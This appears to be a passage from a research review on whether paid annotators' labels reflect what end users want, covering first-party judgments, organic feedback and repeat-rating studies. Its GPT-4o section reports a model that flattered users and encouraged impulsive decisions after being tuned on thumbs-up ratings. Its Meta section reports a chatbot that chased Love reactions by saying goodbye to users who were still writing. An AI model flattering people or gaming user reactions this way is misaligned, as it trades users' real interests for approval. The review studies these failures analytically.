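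Memory may explain part of the owners' advantage. In the experiment with the 44% saving, the better list was Google's actual top ten, which owners may have remembered seeing. The comparison of results from 12th place down avoids this problem, and owners still needed 21% fewer judgments. "Better" also means "ranked higher by Google", and an owner may have had good reasons to disagree with that ranking.

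The sixth experiment tested a change that Google was considering. Assessors judging other people's queries disliked it, while people judging their own queries were about neutral. The neutral result was closer to what Google measured in live traffic. The researchers published no details of the change or the traffic, so this case is only suggestive.

Mistakes in judging a stranger's request don't always matter. Chouldechova and Mease describe earlier work by Ellen Voorhees, who found that comparisons of search systems changed little whether the person who wrote a search topic or someone else judged the results. Misreadings can cancel out over many queries and judges, but less easily within one annotator's labels.

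### Searchers and hired labelers at Bing

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing collects judgments from searchers themselves. Employees, contractors and members of the public rate results as good, neutral or bad during their own searches or soon afterward. At the time of the study, these ratings provided about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. The researchers used these pairs to check how well other people's labels predicted searchers' preferences.

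Bing's best crowdworkers, who had extra training and close supervision, were 19% more accurate than its typical crowdworkers. Employees, mostly scientists and engineers who work on search quality, were 24% more accurate than the typical crowdworkers, and GPT-4 was 28% more accurate. The paper gives no absolute figures, so we don't know how often the typical crowdworker was wrong. GPT-4 had an advantage because the researchers used the prompt that had worked best in their own tests.

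The paper also describes a typical mistake in which annotators don't realize that someone typed a website's name to go there, so they don't give the search engine credit for finding the site. Adding annotators can't correct a misunderstanding that most of them share. If each annotator independently misreads such a query 70% of the time, a majority vote of three will be wrong 78% of the time, and a majority vote of five 84%.

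Searchers can write down some of what they know. Thomas and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations in which assessors think up a topic and then label documents for it. These assessors know what they meant but have no personal use for the documents. Including the assessor's account of which documents should count in the prompt raised GPT-4's agreement with the assessors by an average of 0.06 on the kappa scale. A shorter description of the topic added 0.01. The gains may be small because GPT-4 could already infer most of what the assessors meant, which would be harder with a request about someone's own life.

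### Outsiders' readings of emotions

Emotion research has compared people's own labels with those of outsiders more directly. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users submit 729 of their own recent posts and mark the emotions each one expressed, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six outsiders then labeled each post from the same list. The researchers paid both groups at similar rates, so pay can't explain the disagreement between them.

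Agreement between the author and the outsiders' majority vote, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. On average, outsiders of the same age group, gender and race as the author picked 39% of the emotions the author had reported, while those who differed in at least two of these ways picked 35%. In both groups, only about a third of the emotions they picked were ones the author had reported.

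Outsiders identified the author's feelings best when the author used words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did worse when the text did not express the feeling. For example, one author introduced a pet dove called Toki in two short sentences and reported love, excitement and optimism. Outsiders also had trouble with Reddit posts shown without the rest of the conversation, and they saw emotion in posts that the authors considered neutral.

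Li and colleagues treat the authors' labels as correct, although some of those labels looked careless. Each author labeled a post only once, so some of the disagreement may come from authors who would have labeled the same post differently on another day.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) reports a similar gap for speech. In one of its two datasets, speakers rated their own feelings right after a monologue of about two minutes. Observers' ratings agreed with the speakers' at 0.30 on whether the feeling was positive or negative, and at −0.04 on whether the speaker was calm or excited, where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no agreement. The score also falls when one group's ratings are higher overall than the other's.

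In the other dataset, actors rated their own performances after watching the recordings, and their ratings agreed with observers' much more closely, at 0.78 and 0.56. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing probably explains this, although acted emotions may also be easier to read. If they are right, people who look back at their own old requests may judge them partly as an outsider would.

The gap was also narrower for some subjects than for others. Models predicted speakers' own positive or negative ratings well (0.6 to 0.8) when the subject mattered greatly to them, but hardly at all when it was unimportant to them. These figures are rough because a language model estimated the importance and also made some of the best predictions.

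First-party labels aren't better for every purpose. *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (2023), a review, counts 13 datasets labeled by the participants and 30 labeled by outsiders, and it cites a study suggesting that outsiders' labels may be more robust. The person who asks a question knows best what they wanted, but they often ask because they don't know the answer, so an annotator with time to check the facts may be better at spotting a false answer. Thomas and colleagues likewise warn that distracting captions and unreliable results can sway searchers.

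### Answers with and without personal memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) applies first-party judgment to chatbot answers. The researchers recruited 87 people through Prolific and paid them $14 an hour. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile of themselves and a list of their recent questions. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month.

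For each question, software retrieved nine of these memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer with the memories and one without. The instruction for using the memories was conservative (in effect, to use them only if they improved the answer), ordinary or aggressive. From each person's 100 pairs of answers, a language model selected the 15 in which the memories made the biggest difference.

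Participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive and rated it much better than the other, slightly better or about the same. They knew from the instructions that the answers differed in their use of memory, but the labels on the answers didn't show which was which. After removing incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other suspicious work, the researchers had 821 judgments, or about nine per person.

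| | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative instruction | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary instruction | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive instruction | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary instruction | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary instruction | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary instruction | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

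The gap of 3.2 points under the ordinary instruction could easily be due to chance, because its standard error would be about 3 points even if all 821 judgments had used that instruction. The differences between models are clearer. Participants preferred Gemini's answers without memories about twice as often as those with them, but tended to prefer the answers with memories for GPT-5.2 and Claude.

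These percentages describe pairs that the researchers selected because the memories had changed the answer a lot. In ordinary use, many answers would hardly change, and presumably a larger share of people would have no preference.

One participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. The answer that used memories put the main session at noon, because the participant's profile listed that as their most productive time. The participant considered the generic answer much better and gave no reason. An outsider who had read the profile could reasonably have chosen the answer that used memories.

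GPT-5.2 made similar misjudgments when the researchers used it as an outside judge. They gave it the question, the memories and both answers, and tested it on the 291 pairs in which the participant had called one answer much better. It predicted the participant's choice 58.1% of the time, or 59.6% with a list of criteria. Always picking the answer without memories would have been right 55.0% of the time. When the researchers combined its verdicts from both orders of presentation, it favored the answer with memories in 67% of pairs, while participants favored it in 45%.

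An even simpler rule, which doesn't require reading the question or the answers, is to choose the answer with memories for GPT-5.2 and Claude and the answer without them for Gemini. The published figures for each model imply that participants' strong preferences favored these answers. The rule would match 187 of the 291 choices, or 64%, which is better than the previous rule. It was chosen with hindsight, but its result suggests that many choices depended on how well a model handled the memories.

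The researchers then trained their own reward model on participants' choices. It compares the two answers on 12 features, and it correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of people it had not trained on. Headings and length had the largest weights. Participants were more likely to prefer the answer with memories if it had more headings and was longer than the other. The relevance of the memories had the third-largest weight. Because the model uses the same weights for everybody, it learned what participants tended to want in common, and its accuracy is not evidence that their individual tastes can be learned.

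### The same choice three days later

Ten participants judged a total of 75 of their pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). The choice was the same in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called one answer much better (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (58.6%). With so few comparisons, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

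So people who know what they meant can still be quite inconsistent about which answer they prefer. One reason may be that participants no longer needed the answers, since they were judging responses to old questions that ChatGPT had presumably already answered. For example, someone whose presentation is over can still say which schedule looks better, but no longer has to follow it.

The researchers describe their model's 72.8% accuracy as close to the 73.9% retest agreement. But retest agreement is only a lower bound on the highest achievable accuracy, which is between 74 and 85% here if we treat every changed answer as a switch to the other side. Individual taste could therefore account for anywhere from almost no additional percentage points to about 12.

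### Judging on a stranger's behalf

Outsiders have, on average, judged personalized answers similarly. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), three paid annotators compared personalized answers with generic ones. The personal details came from real people's chatbot conversations, but the prompts came from a separate dataset. The annotators therefore had to judge how well an answer to one stranger's prompt suited another stranger.

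The three annotators rated the personalized answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. The comparable figure for participants judging answers to their own questions under the ordinary instruction is 61.3%. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the studies used different models and prompts, and it doesn't show that outsiders can tell which answer a particular person would choose. The annotators agreed with each other only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.31), and Zhang and colleagues write that ideally the user should be the judge.

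Some tastes may carry over to other people's requests more easily. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers rated 2,000 research ideas that language models had written for 400 requests submitted to a research platform. A reward model trained on the first researcher's ratings put pairs of ideas in the first researcher's order 77% of the time and in the second's order 75% of the time. A model trained on the second researcher's ratings matched the second researcher's order 80% of the time and the first's 75% of the time.

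Gu and colleagues describe what the models learned as "research taste". That is plausible, because scientists have views on what makes an idea interesting no matter who proposed it. But the two researchers were judging ideas for a stranger's project, which they wouldn't have to carry out. The experiment can't show whether they would make the same choices for themselves, when a choice might commit them to a year's work.

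### Whose request it is and who lives with the answer

These groups differ in how far the request is the judge's own and in how far the judge has to live with the answer.

| Who judges | Whose request it is | Who lives with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR annotators | A stranger's: they judge summaries of other people's posts | Nobody in the study |
| PRISM participants | Their own, but written for a study | The participant, for the rest of the conversation |
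| Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Their own, from earlier ordinary use | Mostly nobody, because the need has passed |
| Ordinary end users | Their own, at the time they need it | The end user, and sometimes other people |

Which of the annotators' judgments carry over to end users also depends on the criteria those users apply. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all with a technical background, about how they test language models for themselves. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing answers side by side. Asked about their criteria, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well an answer fits into their workflow. An outsider can check correctness and clarity with some effort, but usually can't observe how well an answer fits into someone else's workflow.

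TL;DR annotators can identify summaries that are inaccurate, confusing or missing the main point, and end users would mostly object to the same faults. But their labels are poor evidence of how long or detailed a summary each annotator would want of something they needed to read. Differences between the labels from different annotator IDs also don't show how much end users differ, because these annotators had no use for the summaries.

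PRISM supports somewhat stronger conclusions because its participants knew what they meant by their prompts. Their scores can show that people want different answers to similar questions in the kinds of conversations the study asked for. The scores are weaker evidence of how often end users disagree in practice, or of how strongly they would prefer one answer if they had to act on it.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that adding personal details doesn't reliably please people, and that a language model with access to those details can badly overestimate how welcome they are. The study collected only nine judgments per person, which is too few to establish anyone's lasting tastes. It also left out sensitive material and questions that depended on attachments or earlier conversation. The asker's knowledge may matter most for those requests.

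Even an end user's judgment is incomplete if they give it right after reading the answer. Someone who asks for help wording a complaint to their landlord can say at once whether they like the letter, but they will learn only later whether it worked.

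## Feedback from ordinary use of a product

Companies can record how users respond to a model's output as organic feedback. For example, a user who has read a draft complaint to their landlord can press thumbs up, ask for a firmer second paragraph, rewrite the text, copy it into an email or close the window. This feedback comes from people with real requests, so it seems a natural standard for checking whether paid annotators want what end users want, although users react for many reasons and usually don't react at all.

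| Feedback | How it becomes training data | What no feedback can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji | A model learns to predict which answers get a reaction | The user was content, was annoyed, or never presses buttons |
| Choice between two answers | The chosen and rejected answers form a preference label | The user saw only one answer, or ignored the question |
| Follow-up complaint or thanks | A language model sorts the messages into praise and criticism of the previous answer | The user was satisfied, gave up or moved on |
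| Edit | The user's version shows what they wanted instead | The draft was good enough, or the user threw it away |
| Copying, scrolling and reading time | A model learns which behavior goes with a preferred answer | The user had no need to copy or scroll |

### Who reacts

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and adds that these users often hold extreme opinions. Suppose 90% of users are content with long answers and 10% hate them. If 1% of the contented users press thumbs up and 10% of the others press thumbs down, 53% of the ratings will be negative.

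ChatGPT also occasionally asks a user to pick the better of two answers, and the choice is an ordinary preference label. Edits carry more information, but they come only from people who work on a text inside the product. *DRIFT* describes a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues that infers a writer's preferences from edits.

Estimates of how often people give feedback in conversation depend heavily on what counts as feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who shared their logs in exchange for free access to GPT models. About 17% criticized the previous answer, 1% praised it and 82% did neither. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them.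 They also counted rephrased requests and questions about missing information as negative feedback, which probably explains most of the difference.

Every user's behavior provides some feedback, but it is harder to interpret. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used signs such as whether a person replied and how long the reply was. It also treated quitting the conversation as a likely sign of a poor response, although people also quit when they have what they needed.

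Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the problem as a product:

copied = liked × inclined to copy,

where each term is 1 or 0. Suppose users like 60% of answers to factual questions and 60% of answers in casual chat, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the chat answers they like. They then copy 30% of factual answers and 3% of chat answers. Among the answers nobody copied, users liked 43% of the factual ones and 59% of the chat ones. A reward model that treated silence as dislike would conclude that people like factual answers ten times as often.

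The researchers address this by training one network to estimate how likely a user is to like an answer and another to estimate how likely they are to react. They prove that the method gives an unbiased training objective if the estimates are right. But copies alone give only the product of these two probabilities. A copying rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users liked the answer and half of those copied it, or that 30% liked it and all of them copied it. The researchers tested the method on reactions they simulated from existing labeled datasets, so it is unclear how well it separates the two probabilities in real logs.

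Some users also react to answers more readily than others. An annotator's scoring habit cancels out when they compare two answers, but a user sees only one answer, so this difference can't cancel out in the same way.

### Testing users with two unequal models

Users choosing between two answers have little reason to choose carefully. A company can't easily check their choices, because it doesn't control what they ask and can't require them to judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of known relative quality and counting how often each user picks the stronger model's answer.

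Let μ be the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins when people judge attentively. If η again stands for attentiveness and careless choices are coin flips, as in the model for paid annotators,

share of choices for the stronger model = 0.5 + η × (μ − 0.5).

If μ is 0.74, a user who picks the stronger model 62% of the time has an η of 0.5. After 50 choices, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.29, so the user could easily be anything from careless to quite attentive. If the second model is much weaker (μ = 0.98), the standard error for the same η falls to about 0.13.

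Cai and Li's algorithm therefore combines information from many users. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness is distributed, estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices, updates the distribution and repeats. It also needs outside information about μ, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly careless (η = 0.2) with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. This would use hired judges to check users, the opposite of using organic feedback to check annotators.

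The method was tested on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model determined the attentive choices, and the rest were random. In all four main tests, removing the 20% of users who seemed least attentive improved the language model trained on the choices. Its win rate over the starting model rose from 63% to 67% in one test, by 6 points in two others and by 1 point in the fourth. When both answers in a choice came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%. With perfect knowledge of who was attentive, it would have been 67%.

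No real person took part, and the main tests assume the same μ for everyone. Suppose an attentive user likes the weaker model's short answers and picks them half the time. The formula gives this user an η of 0, the same as someone who never reads the answers. Filtering would then remove a user whom personalization is supposed to serve. Cai and Li suggest clustering users or taking their prompts into account when μ differs between people.

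### Mouse movements and gaze

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) calls its participants users, but they were paid annotators who were recruited on Mechanical Turk and wrote their own questions. The 59 workers in the dataset had to meet the platform's quality requirements, choose subjects from a list of Wikipedia titles, ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on them. They also had to choose between two answers before continuing, which gave them more reason to read both than an ordinary user would have.

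The website recorded each worker's mouse position and, through the webcam, roughly where they were looking. People tended to read further into an answer they liked and spend longer on it. On 695 comparisons, models that used only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Its accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data.

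The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With all the features, accuracy was 61%. Mouse data also depends on the length of the answer, because people have to scroll through a long one but can read a short one without touching the mouse.

Chang and colleagues also tried adding the identities of the five most active workers, which either had no effect on the model or made it less accurate. Five people in a small dataset is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that these workers had personal tastes a model could use.

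The researchers then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the results on a ten-point scale. Predictions from text alone improved the average score by 0.12 points, predictions that used mouse data but not gaze by 0.35, and the workers' own choices by 0.11. The predictions are probably not a better record of the workers' preferences than their actual choices. The predictions came with confidence levels that the training could use, while the choices did not, and GPT-4.1-mini was judging general quality.

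### Complaints and praise in chat logs

People criticize answers more often than they praise them, and criticism seems more useful for training. *DRIFT* uses WildFeedback, which labels WildChat conversations by user satisfaction. About 12% contain dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. The method treats an answer that a user criticized as the rejected response, and the model being trained writes the preferred response after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. On WildBench, a test built from real requests, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 55.1 to 58.3.

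Training the same model to prefer the answers that users had praised lowered its score to 44.0 after two rounds. The praised answers came from older GPT models, and a user thanking a model in 2023 doesn't show that its answer was better than what a newer model would write. This age difference may have helped when training with the criticized answers, since the newer model's responses were probably better whether or not anyone had complained.

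To control for this, Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini write three sets of new answers: one to random WildChat requests, one to requests whose original answer drew a complaint, and one to those same requests with the complaint included. They then trained two small models on each set and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short sets of questions, and on WildBench.

| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
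|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but made them much worse on the longer ones. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench requests are already well specified, so a model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. A complaint also shows what one person wanted. If one user asks for labels on a chart and the model learns to add them for everybody, it has turned that user's wish into a general rule.

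*DRIFT*, WildReward and this study all rely on a language model to find feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o-mini missed nearly two thirds of the feedback in fully annotated conversations, and that about 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. Praise can be misleading even when the model finds it. In LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people compare models, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to make the model break its safety rules, and the users were pleased that it had done so.

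Peng and colleagues come closest to comparing reward models trained on organic feedback with conventional ones. Their larger model learned from about 186,000 rated WildChat answers, with no annotators' comparisons. On the hard part of one benchmark, which tests whether a model can ignore misleading style, it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. It scored lower than the best conventional model on another benchmark (86.0% against 95.1%) and on a test of human preferences (62.5% against 64.6%). The models were also built on different language models, so it is unclear how much of these gaps comes from the source of the feedback.

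A few misleading complaints can have a large effect. Users sometimes complained when a model had rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that came from such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. The smaller of their two models then preferred a proper refusal 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. However, when the request was harmless, it preferred the helpful answer 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

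They also found that with the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. This agrees with Barreto and colleagues' theorem about adding raters, and it is an advantage of organic feedback. But the result concerns one model for everyone, and doesn't show whether each user's reactions follow a stable personal pattern.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) tries to learn from WildChat users in a more personal way, partly by rewriting answers to fit their follow-up messages. But its "user-based rewards" rely on Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model, so the model's scores replace the user's own judgment of which answer is better.

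### Annotators' preferences and Love reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot on feedback from both annotators and users. One reward model learned from annotators' comparisons to predict which answers are helpful. Another learned from a million production examples to predict how likely an answer was to get a "Love" reaction, a heart users can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages get one, and the researchers counted all the others as negative examples.

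The researchers kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed and tested three versions of the chatbot that differed in the weight on Love. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on Love | Love reactions from users | Predicted helpfulness | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
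| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% is a relative increase, from about 100 reactions per 100,000 prompts to about 128. The smaller increase is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person can send many.

Users often gave hearts (Love reactions) at the end of a friendly conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The most extreme version sometimes said "bye" repeatedly to a person who was still writing. The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The Love model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

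The experiment shows that a model can get more of a real user reaction while getting worse by annotators' standards, but it doesn't establish that users wanted the opposite of what annotators wanted. Han and colleagues found that love and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, and they attribute the lower helpfulness scores to limited training effort divided among more goals. A reward model also produced those scores, so nobody asked the users whether the answers had become less helpful.

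Love reactions seem to be linked to continued use. People whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, so the hearts don't necessarily reflect how good the answers were.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing it because the model flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

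OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also thinks the ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It didn't measure how much the ratings alone contributed.

Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, employees who knew the company's written principles for model behavior, reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. The company also had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. It chose the users' positive signals over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

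Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate people and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone who reads that their business idea is brilliant may sincerely give the answer a thumbs up because it feels good at the time, and find out only after months of work and lost savings that they needed criticism.

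Measuring behavior over a longer period doesn't necessarily solve this, because people can come back every day to something they would advise a friend to avoid. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were also more likely to return to the new version daily.

The episode is limited evidence about lasting preferences. The people who complained loudly after the launch weren't necessarily the ones who had liked the model in the test, so nobody knows how many users changed their minds, and many may have kept liking it.

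### Public votes and expert judgments

On public arena sites, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Two projects asked experts to judge some of the same pairs without seeing the votes. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two programmers ran the code from 470 conversations and interacted with the results. For *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), two researchers judged 150 pairs of animations of moving dots meant to look like a living creature.

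| | Public votes and experts agree | The two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |
| Animations | 84.3% to 88.7% | 94.9% and 96.2% |

Public voters can be as reliable as experts on one task and clearly less reliable on another. For code, the voters agreed with each expert about as often as the experts agreed with each other. If every pair had one right answer and everyone erred independently, the voters would be right about 91% of the time and the two experts 87% and 94%. For animations, under the same assumptions, the voters would be right about 88% of the time and the experts about 98%.

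High agreement also means that voters and experts mostly applied a common standard, such as whether a program works. That is encouraging for ranking models, but it leaves little room to observe personal taste. Arena visitors are also unusual users. Liu, Zhang and Choi note that people came to the site behind LMSYS to evaluate models, and that their requests include more edge cases and poorly defined tasks than those in WildChat. Visitors who only vote on a test question also don't have to use the answer.

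### Organic feedback as a standard for annotators

Feedback from ordinary use can show that an annotator misjudged what a user wanted from a particular request. For example, the annotator may prefer the long answer, while the user replies "shorter, please".

As a general standard, though, it would sometimes favor the wrong annotators. Suppose two annotators compared answers from GPT-4o before and after the April update, and one consistently chose flattering answers while the other chose answers that pointed out problems. The first would have been the better guide to users according to the A/B test, but by the following week OpenAI preferred the kind of answers the second had chosen.

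Of the three main weaknesses, carelessness is the easiest to deal with, because random choices average out over many users, while the effects of self-selection and short-term appeal don't. A million ratings from the few people who press buttons describe those people precisely, but not other users, and reactions recorded in the moment don't show how users felt a month later. Asking users to choose between two answers avoids some of the problem, since a person's general readiness to react can't favor either answer, but users can still prefer the more flattering one.

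*DRIFT*, WildReward and Meta's experiment all pooled many people's reactions to train a model for everyone, so they can't show how much individual users differ. Personalization researchers would need to know this to judge whether the differences between annotator IDs are realistic. Grouping reactions by user account wouldn't be enough to measure differences in preference. One person may send more complaints than another because they have stricter tastes, ask harder questions, or are more inclined to complain.

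## Studies and corrections that could separate values from artifacts

To find out what causes a pattern in the labels, researchers have to change one condition at a time and check whether the pattern changes with it, because collecting more labels under the same conditions can't separate the possible causes.

| What the researchers change | If the pattern is a taste | If the pattern is an artifact |
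|---|---|---|
| The occasion: the same pair comes back later | The person mostly repeats the choice | Careless choices change, but a fixed rule or a lasting misreading produces the same choice again |
| The ID: a model predicts one person's choices from another's labels | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls if the artifact is personal, but not if everyone shares it |
| The day: a model learns from one session and predicts another | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls if tiredness or mood caused the pattern |
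| The guidelines | The person differs from colleagues in the same way as before | The difference grows, shrinks or reverses |
| The topic or task | The leaning returns wherever it is relevant | The leaning disappears if it came from one task's rules or mix of items |
| The role: paid work, then the person's own requests | The leaning returns | The leaning disappears if it came from the job |

Ines, an annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative", would still prefer factual responses if researchers changed only the occasion, her annotator ID or the day, so they could mistake her reading of the guidelines for a real preference. To discover the misreading, they would have to change the guidelines or ask what she prefers for her own requests.

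### How many repeats it takes

Existing repeat studies of chatbot answers are small. The 68% retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from ten people with only seven or eight repeats each. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators gave 24 repeat ratings on each of three questions, and 16, 18 and 19 of these exactly matched the earlier score. They saw the two responses in reverse order the second time, which takes no extra work. In a preference study, an annotator who always picks the left response would then choose a different response the second time, and so would not appear consistent.

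If someone repeats a share p of their choices, the margin of error after n repeats is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

If an annotator repeats their original choice about 70% of the time, asking 320 questions twice gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points for that rate, and asking 20 twice gives a margin of 20. An annotator who repeats 14 of 20 choices could have a true rate anywhere from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 90%.

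Researchers can measure a group's consistency long before they can measure each annotator ID's. A PRISM participant, who gave only about 46 scores in total, could not feasibly give 320 repeats. For a TL;DR annotator with 3,750 labeled pairs, 320 repeats would add less than 9% to the work. For the same total number of repeats, a group estimate is more precise when they come from more people. If annotators' true rates differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, 16 repeats from each of 20 people would give a margin of error of 6.6 points, compared with 5 points for one repeat from each of 320 people.

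Group results can be highly reproducible even when individual annotators are inconsistent. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, researchers repeatedly split annotators' choices into random halves and estimated the preferred ad placements from each half. The reliability of these estimates was about 0.97, but many annotators could still have been inconsistent, because their errors average out.

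Personalization needs people's leanings to last, but it doesn't need them to repeat every choice. Suppose annotators differ in how often they pick the shorter response, again with a standard deviation of 10 points, and these leanings are stable. If each annotator judges 200 pairs on one day and 200 different pairs on another, their rates on the two days should correlate at about 0.89. With 20 pairs a day, the correlation would be only 0.45. Using separate days also controls for the session, because a passing mood would lower the correlation.

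### Separating the day from the person

Raj's test on later PRISM scores only partly controlled for time, since many participants probably gave all their scores in one sitting. Chew and colleagues had annotators return after two months and found that the occasion mattered nearly as much as the person. *PRISM-X* showed that much longer gaps are also practical.

It also helps if everyone judges the same items. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three fluent Bangla speakers rate the emoji summaries that eight language models had written for 290 sentences. Each person rated every summary, so the researchers could divide the variation in scores by source. Differences in how high each person scored overall accounted for 29% of the variation, and disagreements about particular sentences for 23%. Another 33% was residual variation, which mixes lasting opinions with chance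 because each person rated each summary only once. Separating the two would require a second rating session.

The three people also disagreed about which models were best, which could reflect different tastes or different readings of the task. One of them gave about a third of a point more for every extra emoji, while the others gave less than a tenth of a point or nothing. The task was to rate how well the emojis captured the sentence's emotion, so this person may have reasoned that more emojis capture more of it, or may just like emojis. A second session wouldn't settle this, because both explanations predict the same scores again.

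### Swapping IDs as a placebo

A model that has learned something personal should do worse when given another person's ID. Eldagla and colleagues found no such drop on PRISM or Community Alignment. Chen and colleagues shuffled annotators' names within each item and did find lasting personal differences in how annotators explain their labels. The check also takes little compute. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, reports that shuffling users' personal weights 20 times instead of five changed the measured effect by at most 0.11 percentage points.

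A swap can make a model seem more personalized than it is, because it often changes the topic as well as the person. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tested this with a language model that sorts news articles into 15 categories using six articles from the user's history.

| History the model receives | Accuracy | Gap to the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
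| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other people's articles, matched for category and similar text | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 points |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% | 4.8 points |

The model scored 10 points higher with a user's own history than with a random user's. Most of that gap may come from the articles' topics, because it was still 8.7 points when the model received only the category names of the six articles. For users who had not appeared in training, the advantage over a similar user's history was 0.65 points, which could be chance (95% interval: −1.1 to 2.2).

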